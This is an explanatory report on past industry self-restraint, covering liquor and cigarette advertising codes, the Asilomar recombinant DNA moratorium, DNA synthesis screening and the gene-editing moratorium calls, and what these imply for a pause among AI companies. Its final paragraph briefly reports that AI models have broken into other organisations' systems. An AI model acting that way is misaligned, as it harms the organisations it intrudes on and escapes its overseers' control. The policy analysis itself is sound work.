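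It will be hard to find out whether the AI accord works. Researchers could study Responsible Care because most chemical companies never joined it and the law made all large plants report their emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in more concentrated industries, almost every company tends to adopt a code at the same time, which leaves no non-members to compare them with. The accord's six signatories include all the leading American developers, and they must all hire their auditors by the same day.

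## Advertising codes: agreements among rivals not to compete

A coordinated pause would require AI companies to give up something that wins them customers. Chemical companies did not have to do this under Responsible Care, which called for safer plants. The closest precedents come from advertising, where competing companies have several times agreed to stop using one of their best ways of taking business from each other.

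### Liquor stays off the air

Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol in the United States, ended in 1933. In 1936 the country's distillers agreed not to advertise on radio, and in 1948 they extended the agreement to television, which they treated as "radio with pictures". Their trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, has no document explaining why. *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, an article in The Christian Science Monitor, reports the council's spokeswoman as saying that the distillers were grateful to have their licences back, felt politically insecure and offered the advertising ban as a conciliatory gesture. Brewers and winemakers, who faced less public hostility, made no such promise.

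The promise was easy to keep at first. Distillers could still advertise in print, and as long as they all stayed off the air, none of them lost customers to a rival's broadcasts. Nobody could break it in secret, because a broadcast advertisement is useless unless people notice it. The group was also small. By 1996 the eight members of the council's policy board represented about 90 percent of the spirits sold in the country.

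But the agreement did not restrain brewers. Thomas Hemphill's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (*Regulation*, 1998) reports that spirits fell from 44 percent of the American alcohol market in 1970 to 29 percent in 1995, while beer rose from 45 to 59 percent. Health worries and stricter drink-driving laws probably explain part of the decline. Still, the distillers could see brewers spending $626 million a year on television advertising.

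In autumn 1995, executives at Seagram, a large distiller, wrote a 27-page memorandum on how to abandon the ban. They decided to move gradually on to cable and local stations without a major announcement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*, Seagram showed a whiskey advertisement on cable during a little-watched equestrian event in March 1996, and on a broadcast station in Corpus Christi, Texas, in June. Seagram argued that the ban penalised spirits, since beer and wine faced no restrictions. Two more distillers soon followed. On 7 November, within eight months of Seagram's first advertisement, the council's board voted unanimously to end the ban, which had covered television for 48 years.

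Rivals noticed the breach quickly, but the agreement still collapsed. As in the cartel model, the threat of collapse doesn't deter members who expect to earn more without the agreement, and Seagram wanted it to end. A pause among American AI companies could fail for the same reason if developers outside the pause kept winning their customers.

The threat of a law had also faded. In May 1996 the Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's restrictions on advertising liquor prices, which made a legal ban on broadcast liquor advertising much harder to defend. Seagram had begun advertising on air before the ruling, so the ruling can't explain the first breach, but Hemphill considers it a major reason for the council's vote. President Clinton told the industry to "get back on the ban", and a congressman proposed writing the old ban into law, but neither succeeded. In July 1997 the Federal Communications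 Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, split two to two on whether to investigate.

The television networks had their own reason to refuse liquor advertisements, so they kept most of them off national broadcast television for years after the distillers gave up. ABC, CBS and Fox quickly refused to carry them. Hemphill attributes this to economics, since the networks feared a public outcry and the loss of beer advertising. Even so, Seagram's advertisements had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets by April 1998, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported. NBC agreed to take liquor advertising in December 2001 but abandoned the plan a few months later, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials*.

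### Cigarette makers and their code

Cigarette makers found restraint harder. All of them gain if nobody mentions health, but one company can take customers from the others by reminding smokers of the danger and presenting its brand as milder. It bears only part of the damage to the industry. Calfee (1985), in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, argues that small companies are most likely to do this because most of the damage falls on their larger rivals. Such advertising helped reduce cigarette sales by 2.8 percent in 1953 and 6.1 percent in 1954, as evidence linking smoking to cancer spread. Calfee, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), concluded that the companies could restrain themselves only briefly without government support.

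The FTC, which polices deceptive advertising, gave them that support. It had stopped most health claims by 1955. Companies then competed to advertise the least tar, and between 1957 and 1960 the average tar and nicotine content of cigarettes fell by more than a third. In 1960 the FTC negotiated an industry-wide agreement to drop these claims too, because nobody had proved that less tar was safer. The two leading companies, Reynolds and American Tobacco, had never made such claims, so they lost nothing. Some smaller companies had just launched low-tar brands and could no longer advertise their one advantage. When Reader's Digest tested filter cigarettes again in 1963, their tar content had stopped falling.

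An agreement to stop talking about health therefore seems to have weakened competition to make cigarettes less harmful. The loss may have been smaller than it looked, since later research found that some smokers of low-tar cigarettes inhale more deeply to compensate. AI companies risk a similar loss when they negotiate limits, so they should remain free to compete on safety and to point out when a rival's safeguards are worse.

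In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. That spring, the nine major cigarette makers announced an advertising code. Time reported that they had first checked discreetly with the Justice Department that it would not treat the code as an antitrust violation. The magazine described the code as a clear attempt to forestall or soften FTC regulation. The companies agreed to stop advertising in college newspapers, drop testimonials by athletes, and use no models who were or looked younger than 25. An independent administrator could veto any advertisement and fine companies up to $100,000.

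The code may have helped the companies fend off regulation. In 1965 Congress required a health warning on cigarette packets but barred the FTC for four years from making its own rules on cigarette advertising. The code did little to restrain competition, and the companies increased their spending on television advertising by a third between 1964 and 1967. Time magazine had expected the code to end the use of the tattooed Marlboro men, but the Marlboro Man stayed in American advertisements into the 1990s.

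The code also prohibited most claims about tar, and this was the first part to fail. In 1966 the FTC decided that smokers should have the information after all. Lorillard was about to launch a low-tar brand, and its filtered Kent brand had suffered under the restrictions. It immediately told the administrator that it no longer considered itself bound by the code. Fines were little use because companies could leave. The administrator persuaded the other eight to stay, but American Tobacco, which also had low-tar brands, soon left too.

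### The offer to leave broadcasting

By 1969 the cigarette makers had two new reasons to leave television and radio. From 1967 the FCC required stations that carried cigarette advertising to give free airtime to opponents of smoking. In February 1969 it announced it would propose a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising if Congress let the 1965 law expire that July, as EBSCO recounts.

On 22 July Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, offered the Senate an end to broadcast advertising by all nine companies on 31 December if the broadcasters agreed, and by September 1970 in any case. The companies asked for protection from antitrust law because broadcasters might sue them for triple damages for acting together. The broadcasters stood to lose about $225 million a year. They had proposed a three-year phase-out and were determined to fight an antitrust exemption, according to Time's *Tobacco*.

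Congress solved the problem with the *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* (1970), which banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio from 2 January 1971. The companies no longer needed an agreement, and none of them could withdraw from the restrictions as Lorillard had.

The cigarette makers' conduct fits the antitrust explanation for AI companies' behaviour. They wanted to stop advertising together, saw the law as an obstacle and asked for an exemption. But they were not acting out of concern for their customers' health. Their case shows that a request like Amodei's for help with antitrust law can be sincere, though it reveals little about the motive behind it.

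### Why a ban on competition can suit established companies

Suppose two cigarette companies share a market worth 100 before advertising costs. A campaign costs 20, and a company that advertises alone wins three-quarters of the market.

| | B stays silent | B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 50, 50 | 25, 55 |
| **A advertises** | 55, 25 | 30, 30 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both companies advertise and each ends up with 30. A ban gives each of them 50. It would raise profits even if nobody smoked more, because the companies would no longer spend money competing for the same smokers.

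This works only if advertising mainly moves customers between brands. A Philip Morris executive said in 1971 that this was the main purpose of television advertising. The company had an interest in saying so, but some independent evidence supports the claim. *The effect of the 1971 advertising ban on behavior* (Gallet, 1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes before or after the ban, though it had stimulated competition between the companies before the ban.

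Competition in AI is different because better models also bring in new customers. If advertising by both companies in the example enlarged the market from 100 to 160, each would earn 60 by competing and only 50 under a ban, so both would oppose the ban. AI companies therefore have less to gain from a ban on training larger models than cigarette makers had from leaving television, unless they give enough weight to the danger.

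Before the ban passed, a 1968 report by the stockbroker Smith, Barney estimated that a ban that year would have raised earnings per share by about 25 percent at Reynolds and by more than 60 percent at Lorillard and at Liggett and Myers. The political scientist Gideon Doron cites the report as evidence that the industry knew it would profit from a ban. His article, *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, argues that the companies turned the regulation to their advantage without controlling the regulators. Three members of the House called the bill "sweeping carte blanche protection for a particular industry".

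Doron's argument leaves out some of the pressure on the companies. They made their offer only after the FCC had threatened a ban, and Time described the offer as nearly unconditional surrender. Both accounts can be right, because a company that expects to lose its television advertising anyway has good reason to make sure its competitors lose theirs on the same day.

### What happened after the ban

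The cigarette makers moved much of their advertising elsewhere. These are the amounts they reported, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Television and radio | All other advertising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 217.4 | 97.3 | 314.7 |
| 1971 | 2.2 | 249.4 | 251.6 |
| 1972 | 0 | 257.6 | 257.6 |
| 1973 | 0 | 247.5 | 247.5 |
| 1974 | 0 | 306.8 | 306.8 |

Within a year, the companies had replaced about 70 percent of their former broadcast spending with advertising in newspapers, magazines and other places. On a broader measure that includes promotions, their spending rose from $361 million in 1970 to $491 million in 1975. Inflation accounts for all of that increase, but by 1976 they were spending more than in 1970 even after adjusting for inflation.

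Qi (2011) built a model of the cigarette market to explain this rebound. The published version of the paper, *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, attributes 74 percent of the recovery to the way competition between the companies developed over time and 26 percent to learning. A restraint that saves money at first can therefore save much less once rivals find another way to compete. If AI companies agreed to limit the size of training runs, they would probably spend more on better training methods or on running existing models for longer.

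The ban's effect on profits is less certain. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared several indicators of competition before and after the ban and concluded that the ban had reduced competition. Economists who examined tobacco share prices disagree about whether investors gained.

The ban probably protected established brands. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers became significantly more likely to keep buying the same brand, which makes it harder for a new company to win them over. But they also became more sensitive to price, which would help a newcomer that charged less. Similarly, *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* found that under Quebec's ban on advertising to children, older, better-known cereals gained market share at the expense of newer ones.

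Smoking did not fall as Congress had hoped. Annual sales per adult dropped from 4,197 cigarettes in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970, then rose to 4,112 in 1973. Doron blames the loss of the anti-smoking advertisements, which stations no longer had to broadcast once cigarette advertisements ended. Consumption had fallen by an average of 2.6 percent a year while the anti-smoking advertisements were on the air.

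That is a plausible explanation, but Doron had no similar country without a ban to compare with the United States. The increase was also small, and by 1979 sales per adult had fallen back below their 1970 level. Later evidence suggests that anti-smoking advertising has a modest effect. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999) estimated in *Tobacco Advertising* that a $1.5 billion public education campaign over five years could reduce tobacco use by about 2 percent.

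### The broadcasters' code goes to court

Most commercial television stations subscribed to the National Association of Broadcasters' Television Code, which limited how many commercials they could show and how many minutes of each hour commercials could fill. It also restricted advertising more than one product in a short commercial. Viewers probably liked having fewer interruptions, but limiting the supply of advertising time can also raise its price, and the Justice Department sued in June 1979.

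In March 1982, Judge Harold Greene held in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* that the restriction on multiple products was unlawful in itself, so the court did not need to examine its effects in detail. The restriction forced some advertisers to buy more time than they wanted. Greene left for trial the question of whether the limits on the amount of advertising were lawful.

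The association settled before trial, and the court entered its *Final Judgment* (1982) on 23 November without any admission of wrongdoing. NZPA's *U.S. removes restriction on adverts* reported that broadcasting officials thought all the code's restrictions might eventually be dropped, including those on content. The association abolished the code early in 1983.

The court had found only one of the disputed restrictions unlawful, but the association gave up the rest as well. The cigarette makers had been more careful in 1964, when they consulted the Justice Department before announcing their code. AI companies that want to agree on limits could do the same. They would also reduce their legal risk by keeping rules about prices or customers out of a safety agreement.

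### Codes that companies can keep without protecting anyone

The alcohol and food industries still have advertising codes, which researchers have studied much more closely. Many of these codes limit who sees an advertisement or what it shows, rather than keeping it off the air altogether.

American alcohol companies promise not to advertise where people under the legal drinking age make up more than 28.4 percent of the audience, as *Harmful Marketing* explains. A company can follow this rule and still reach millions of young people, because the rule limits their share of the audience rather than their number. If ten million people watch a football game and 25 percent of them are under age, a brewer can advertise to all 2.5 million of those young people. It can't advertise on a programme with 50,000 viewers if half of them are under age, though that would reach only 25,000.

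The rules about content require more judgement. The companies promise not to associate drinking with success, for instance, but a brewer and a public health researcher may disagree about whether a picture of a party on a yacht does so. Researchers who check advertisements against the codes find many breaches. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing* reports that 82 percent of a small sample of alcohol companies' Facebook advertisements broke at least one guideline. *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2016), a systematic review of studies of what the advertisements contained and who saw them, concluded that the codes were failing to protect vulnerable people, especially the young.

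These researchers favour stricter controls, and a high rate of breaches partly reflects how strictly they read the codes. Finding breaches is also easier than showing that a code changes how much people drink. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a 2025 review of earlier reviews, found no sound evidence on whether self-regulation affects drinking.

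How well food companies' pledges on advertising to children appear to work depends heavily on what researchers measure. Corporations and Health Watch's *The Impact of Initiatives to Limit the Advertising of Food* (2013) summarises a review of evidence from several countries. Industry-sponsored reports found remarkably high compliance with voluntary codes, while peer-reviewed papers found that children still saw a lot of advertising for unhealthy food.

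Both findings can be true, because a pledge may cover only programmes made for children, who also watch talent shows and sport with their parents. A company that moves its advertisements from cartoons to talent shows would score perfectly in an audit of the pledge, but a researcher who counted the advertisements children saw might find no improvement. Companies in the industry's main US programme also choose their own nutritional standards. *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children* (Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris, 2023) cites earlier research which found that heavily advertised products allowed under the pledge were not nutritious by independent standards.

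Funding also seems to influence which evidence companies use. *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy* examined food industry submissions to international consultations on preventing disease. The submissions cited peer-reviewed articles eight times in support of self-regulation or schemes run jointly with governments, and every one of those articles had industry funding or authors with industry links. Those links don't make the articles wrong, but they are a reason to check whether a favourable study of an AI company's commitments measures the danger or only compliance with the company's own rules.

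Some companies that sign food pledges advertise more unhealthy food than companies that don't. *The impact of industry self-regulation on television marketing* found that in Australia in November 2011, signatories showed 0.36 unhealthy food advertisements an hour at times when children were watching, compared with 0.17 for other companies. *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing* reports similar comparisons, including some from the United States and Mexico. The difference may reflect which companies join rather than what the pledge does, as with the dirtier chemical companies in Responsible Care. Large companies that sell snacks to children advertise heavily and have the most reason to sign.

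Complaints offer little protection when an industry body decides them. *Food Advertising to Children in New Zealand* (Sing, Mackay and colleagues, 2020) examined 16 complaints, of which the self-regulator had rejected 12. *Effectiveness of advertising complaint mechanisms in South Africa* found that the industry-funded regulator had accepted, without requiring proof, an advertiser's claim that an advertisement had not aired. Some of the rejected complaints may have been weak, but a body that depends on advertisers for its income has a reason to interpret a vague rule in their favour.

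### Which agreements held

| Agreement | Was a breach obvious? | Cost of complying | Companies | Threat of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquor off television, 1948–96 | Yes | Low, then rising as beer gained | Few | Strong at first, weak by the end | Held for 48 years |
| No tar claims for cigarettes, from 1960 | Yes | Low for the leaders, high for some smaller companies | Few | Strong until the FTC changed its policy | Broke after six years |
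| Present alcohol codes | Often a matter of opinion | Low | Many | Weak | Researchers find frequent breaches |
| Present food pledges | Yes, for a narrow rule | Low, if companies can advertise elsewhere | Many | Varies by country | Companies comply, but children still see the advertisements |

The liquor ban lasted longest, and it began with all four advantages: breaches were obvious, complying cost little, few companies were involved, and the threat of legislation was credible. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each advantage mattered. But the cost of complying seems especially important, because both older agreements broke when a company saw a large gain from leaving. Seagram wanted to compete with beer, and Lorillard had a new brand to sell.

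A short AI pause would have some of these advantages. Only a few companies would need to join, and a delay of several weeks would burden them much less than one of several years. But the threat of law is weaker, since the White House prefers self-regulation. A clear rule, such as no training runs above a stated size before a stated date, would at least avoid the arguments over wording that weaken the alcohol codes.

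The biggest difference is that Seagram's rivals could detect its breach by watching television, while OpenAI can't see what Google DeepMind is training. An agreement to delay releases would be much easier to check, but companies could still train dangerous models and use them internally.

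## Biotechnology: moratoria and screening pledges

In 1974, biologists agreed to postpone some of their own experiments because of a danger that nobody had demonstrated, and people who want AI companies to pause often cite this example. Companies play a larger part in two later cases. Suppliers of synthetic DNA have screened orders under a joint code since 2009, and makers of gene therapies have called for a ten-year halt to editing the DNA of future children.

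### Seven months without certain experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. They could put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied the foreign genes and might use them to make valuable proteins such as insulin. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. Her instructor urged Berg to stop the experiment in case the bacteria spread cancer-causing genes among people (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*), and Mertz gave it up.

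Other researchers soon made such experiments much easier. In July 1974, eleven scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer et al., 1974), asking researchers worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small DNA rings found in bacteria. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA.

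They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, to have guidelines written, and called for an international meeting in early 1975. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It was an easier request than a pause in AI training because it covered only two types of experiment and scientists would reconsider it at a planned meeting.

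That meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that the research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, but that a few experiments should remain forbidden. The original moratorium had lasted seven months.

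The NIH guidelines, issued in June 1976, set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to laboratories with airlocks and protective clothing. For riskier work, scientists also had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

Scientists kept a seven-month moratorium without any enforcement, but sixteen months after Asilomar the voluntary agreement was weakening. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". This was one reason he issued the guidelines before finishing the environmental study that the law seemed to require.

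### What enforced the rules

The 1976 guidelines restrained mostly academics, because there was hardly any industry yet. NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the guidelines, and other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded. No federal law backed the guidelines. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, and all of them failed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

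Scientists helped defeat the bills. In February 1977 NIH invited leading researchers to hear passages from the proposed laws, including the heavy penalties. Fredrickson writes that they soon lost their indifference and made strong appeals to Congress. These scientists, who had much less money at stake, set a precedent for the AI companies that promised restraint in Seoul and then opposed California's SB 1047.

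The scientists argued, with good reason, that guidelines were better than a law because NIH could revise them as evidence came in. NIH eased the rules several times from 1979. In 1981 it exempted experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of studies used, as Johnson (1982) reported to Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. No experiment had caused an epidemic. But NIH had included no procedure for revising the first version of the guidelines, so they barely changed for two and a half years while the science moved on.

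Dependence on public funding did not guarantee compliance either. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which relied on such funding, used a ring of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory was racing others to clone the rat insulin gene, which had obvious commercial value. An observer in a neighbouring laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Yi writes that the team kept working with the results for a time after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed them.

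### How companies behaved

Two signatories of the 1974 letter, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had a commercial interest in the technology within months. Stanford applied for a patent on their methods in November 1974, and in April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. The patent application didn't break the moratorium, which covered only certain experiments. But some of the people deciding how cautious to be worked at institutions that would profit if the research went ahead.

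Sources disagree about whether companies had to follow the NIH guidelines. The National Library of Medicine says federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. Johnson, writing at the time, says that the guidelines didn't cover privately funded research and that most companies chose to follow them. Fredrickson says only that the government had asked regulators to use their existing powers over private research. The evidence therefore favours Johnson's account.

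A restraint can succeed by pushing a company towards a safer method. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment, so Boyer had chemists build an artificial gene for Genentech instead. This avoided the strictest rules and also much of the danger, because NIH had written those rules for fragments of natural DNA that might contain unknown viruses.

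Other companies chose their locations with local rules in mind. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), stopped recombinant DNA work for three months while a board of residents studied the risks. The city then passed rules stricter than NIH's. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Walter Gilbert, a Harvard professor and co-founder of Biogen, moved some of his experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory to avoid delays. In California, Genentech and its rival Cetus settled in towns where they expected less regulation.

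But in 1980 Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory because it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. Its main objection was to an annual permit review, which could have closed an expensive plant at any time. An executive explained that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while neighbouring cities were unpredictable. The next year, residents of neighbouring Somerville opposed a laboratory planned by another company, the Genetics Institute, which gave up on the site.

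OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 might drive AI companies out of California. Biogen's choice suggests that companies will tolerate strict rules to stay near the people they want to hire, as long as the rules are stable. The drug industry came to value the NIH guidelines. When the Food and Drug Administration later supported abolishing them, the manufacturers' association asked NIH to keep them, according to the Pink Sheet's *Recombinant DNA Research*.

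### Who decided what Asilomar would discuss

Historians have criticised the organisers of Asilomar for limiting the discussion to technical risks they were qualified to judge. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced at the opening session that participants would not discuss human genetic engineering or military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who would control the research, and they didn't invite him. Yi adds that Berg knew about Stanford's patent application and worried that publicity about it would derail the safety discussions.

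The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree in under four days. It also kept scientists who wanted to do the experiments in control. The group Science for the People argued that the public should take part in these decisions because laboratories affected the communities around them.

Fredrickson criticizes the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines for consulting too few experts on infectious disease, who could have told them that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In his view, limiting the discussion to insiders made the rules too strict.

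The Cambridge residents' board added safety requirements and let nearly all the research continue, which is evidence against the fear that outsiders would ban it. Its members included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders, and none stood to lose a grant. AI companies that want outsiders to trust their danger thresholds could let a similar group help set them.

### DNA companies that screen their customers

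Laboratories now order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts how a reporter for The Guardian ordered a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat in 2006. In 2009, five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and promised to apply a common screening protocol to every gene they were asked to make. Members check whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate. The consortium had 23 members by 2022. It updated the protocol in 2017 and 2024.

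The consortium's founders had about 80 percent of the market, according to *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009). IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* gives roughly the same share for the larger consortium, while AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says only that members have most of the world's capacity.

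Screening can cover most of the DNA market and still miss most suppliers. Suppose four large companies make 80 percent of synthetic DNA and sixteen small ones make the rest. If only the large companies screen, screening covers 80 percent of the market but only 20 percent of suppliers, and a malicious customer needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Monrad and colleagues (2026), whose organisation Sentinel Bio funds work on biological security, therefore count companies as well as sales. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they set a goal for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

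Screening also puts members at a disadvantage, because they must pay for software and for staff to review suspicious orders. Suppose an order sells for 100 and costs 90 to make and 4 to screen. A member earns 6. A rival that doesn't screen can charge 98 and earn 8, while benefiting from the reputation that members have paid for.

Outsiders know little about how well members follow the protocol. The consortium tests a company's screening before it can join, but as of 2022 it required no later tests. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the orders. This result shows that screening worked poorly, but not that companies broke their promises, because a company could have followed the protocol exactly and still shipped the order.

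Publishing detailed audits of suppliers might do harm by showing criminals which ones to use. Monrad and colleagues want companies to disclose enough to build trust without making the weakest supplier easy to identify. AI companies face the same problem with their security. In both industries, a government inspector who can see confidential results and impose penalties would be more useful than a public score.

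### The companies ask for a law

For years the US government only recommended screening. In April 2024 it began to make screening a condition of research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that scientists with federal life sciences grants would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. They issued a new one on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

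The new policy is much stronger. Suppliers to federally funded scientists must use screening tools that a government agency has verified, check their customers, and report suspicious orders. Officials will also run their own tests of whether the screening works. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

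The U.S. DNA screening policy applies to federal grantees but not to private buyers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. The first NIH guidelines, issued fifty years ago, were also enforced through conditions on federal funding and also left out the private sector.

Leading suppliers have asked Congress to make screening mandatory. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require it. Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Ginkgo Bioworks and Integrated DNA Technologies (one of the consortium's five founders) among the bill's supporters. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) cites industry support as one reason mandatory screening has gained political momentum.

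The competition explanation predicts this behaviour. The companies took on a cost, lost some of their advantage to rivals that didn't, and asked for a rule that would bind everyone. In the example above, a law would raise the costs of the rival that doesn't screen by 4, so if the rival still charged 98, it would earn 4 instead of 8.

A law would also require little of the companies supporting it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the bill for setting standards that many leading American companies already meet. Their support therefore also fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. The earlier test, whether a law exempts small companies, can't show whether that is their motive here, because exempting small suppliers would defeat the purpose of screening. Whatever the companies' motives, the law would make it harder to buy dangerous DNA.

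In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for mandatory DNA synthesis screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They had a good reason to sign, since a terrorist who got help from a chatbot might still need to buy DNA, but the duty they endorsed would fall on DNA manufacturers rather than AI firms.

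### The call to stop editing future children

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child could pass the change on to later generations, whereas most gene therapies change only the patient's body. In March 2015 Edward Lanphier, who ran the gene-editing company Sangamo BioSciences, and four colleagues asked scientists not to edit human reproductive cells. They worried partly that a public outcry would hold back therapies for patients, which were Sangamo's business. In December the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in the clinic until it was safe and had broad public support.

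The 2015 statements did not stop He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in November 2018 that he had edited the DNA of twin girls to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. In March 2019 leading scientists called for a moratorium under which countries would "voluntarily commit to not approve" clinical uses unless certain conditions were met (quoted in BioSpace, *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing*).

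The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies in the field, joined two scientific societies in calling for a 10-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing (*Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They argued that heritable editing was unsafe and that countries had not agreed on its ethics. One of the societies, ISCT (2025), added that heritable editing had few uses and that alternative therapies were improving quickly. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the appeal has no legal force.

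Some companies ignored the call. In the autumn of 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. Another, Manhattan Genomics, was pursuing the technology. In November the three organisations repeated their position in response to commercial efforts to normalise heritable editing, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Smith and Hunt (2026) renewed the call in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, citing a lack of medical need among their reasons.

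### Do companies support halts only to things they don't sell?

| Restraint | Supporters | What it would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year halt to heritable editing | Makers of other gene therapies | Almost nothing |
| Mandatory DNA screening | Heads of AI companies | Almost nothing |
| Mandatory DNA screening | Leading DNA suppliers | Little, because they already screen |
| Deferral of certain experiments, 1974 | Scientists in the field | Months of research |

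The first two cases fit the idea well. The DNA suppliers sell the product they want regulated, but screening stops very few sales. Only the scientists of 1974 gave up work that mattered to them, and they were not yet running companies. How much a group would have to give up therefore seems to be a better guide to whether it will support a restraint than whether it sells the product.

The makers of gene therapies may still be sincere. People who think heritable editing is wrong don't start companies to do it, so one would expect the companies that oppose it to sell something else. They also understand the technology, and their safety concerns are reasonable. But their support for a moratorium is weak evidence of what they would do if the danger came from their own products.

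The same reasoning can't excuse the heads of AI companies, who say their own product might be catastrophic and sell it anyway. None of the heads of the three leading companies signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, as one would expect. Amodei's view that a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest agreement to reach is also unsurprising, since no AI company earns much from that use.

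### Could AI have its own Asilomar?

Asilomar is the usual model for people who hope that AI developers will restrain themselves. The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI principles there in 2017, six years before its pause letter. But the biologists had several advantages that AI companies lack.

The biologists who agreed to pause recombinant DNA research in the 1970s mostly depended on public money, so the NIH could turn their agreement into rules they had to follow. AI companies get most of their money from customers and investors, many of whom want them to move faster.

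Biologists also build their careers on published work, and an experiment that broke the rules was hard to publish or patent. The breach at UCSF led people to question whether the university could patent its insulin clones. An AI company can profit from a model without revealing how the company trained it.

The moratorium also left biologists plenty of other work, whereas a pause in frontier training would stop the most important work at OpenAI or Anthropic. The participants at Asilomar could agree on precautions within days because microbiologists already knew how to contain dangerous organisms, but AI companies do not yet know how to control much more capable models.

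Finally, the biologists' restraint became easier to accept because each year without an accident justified looser rules. The AI incidents of 2026 are evidence against loosening rules, so an AI moratorium would be more likely to need extending just as companies grew impatient with it.

The 1974 letter is still a good model for a first step. AI companies could defer one or two specific activities, such as letting a new model help train its successor without human supervision, and set a date within the year to decide what to do next. The scientists did the same without knowing whether the danger was real, whereas AI companies have already seen their models break into other organisations' systems.

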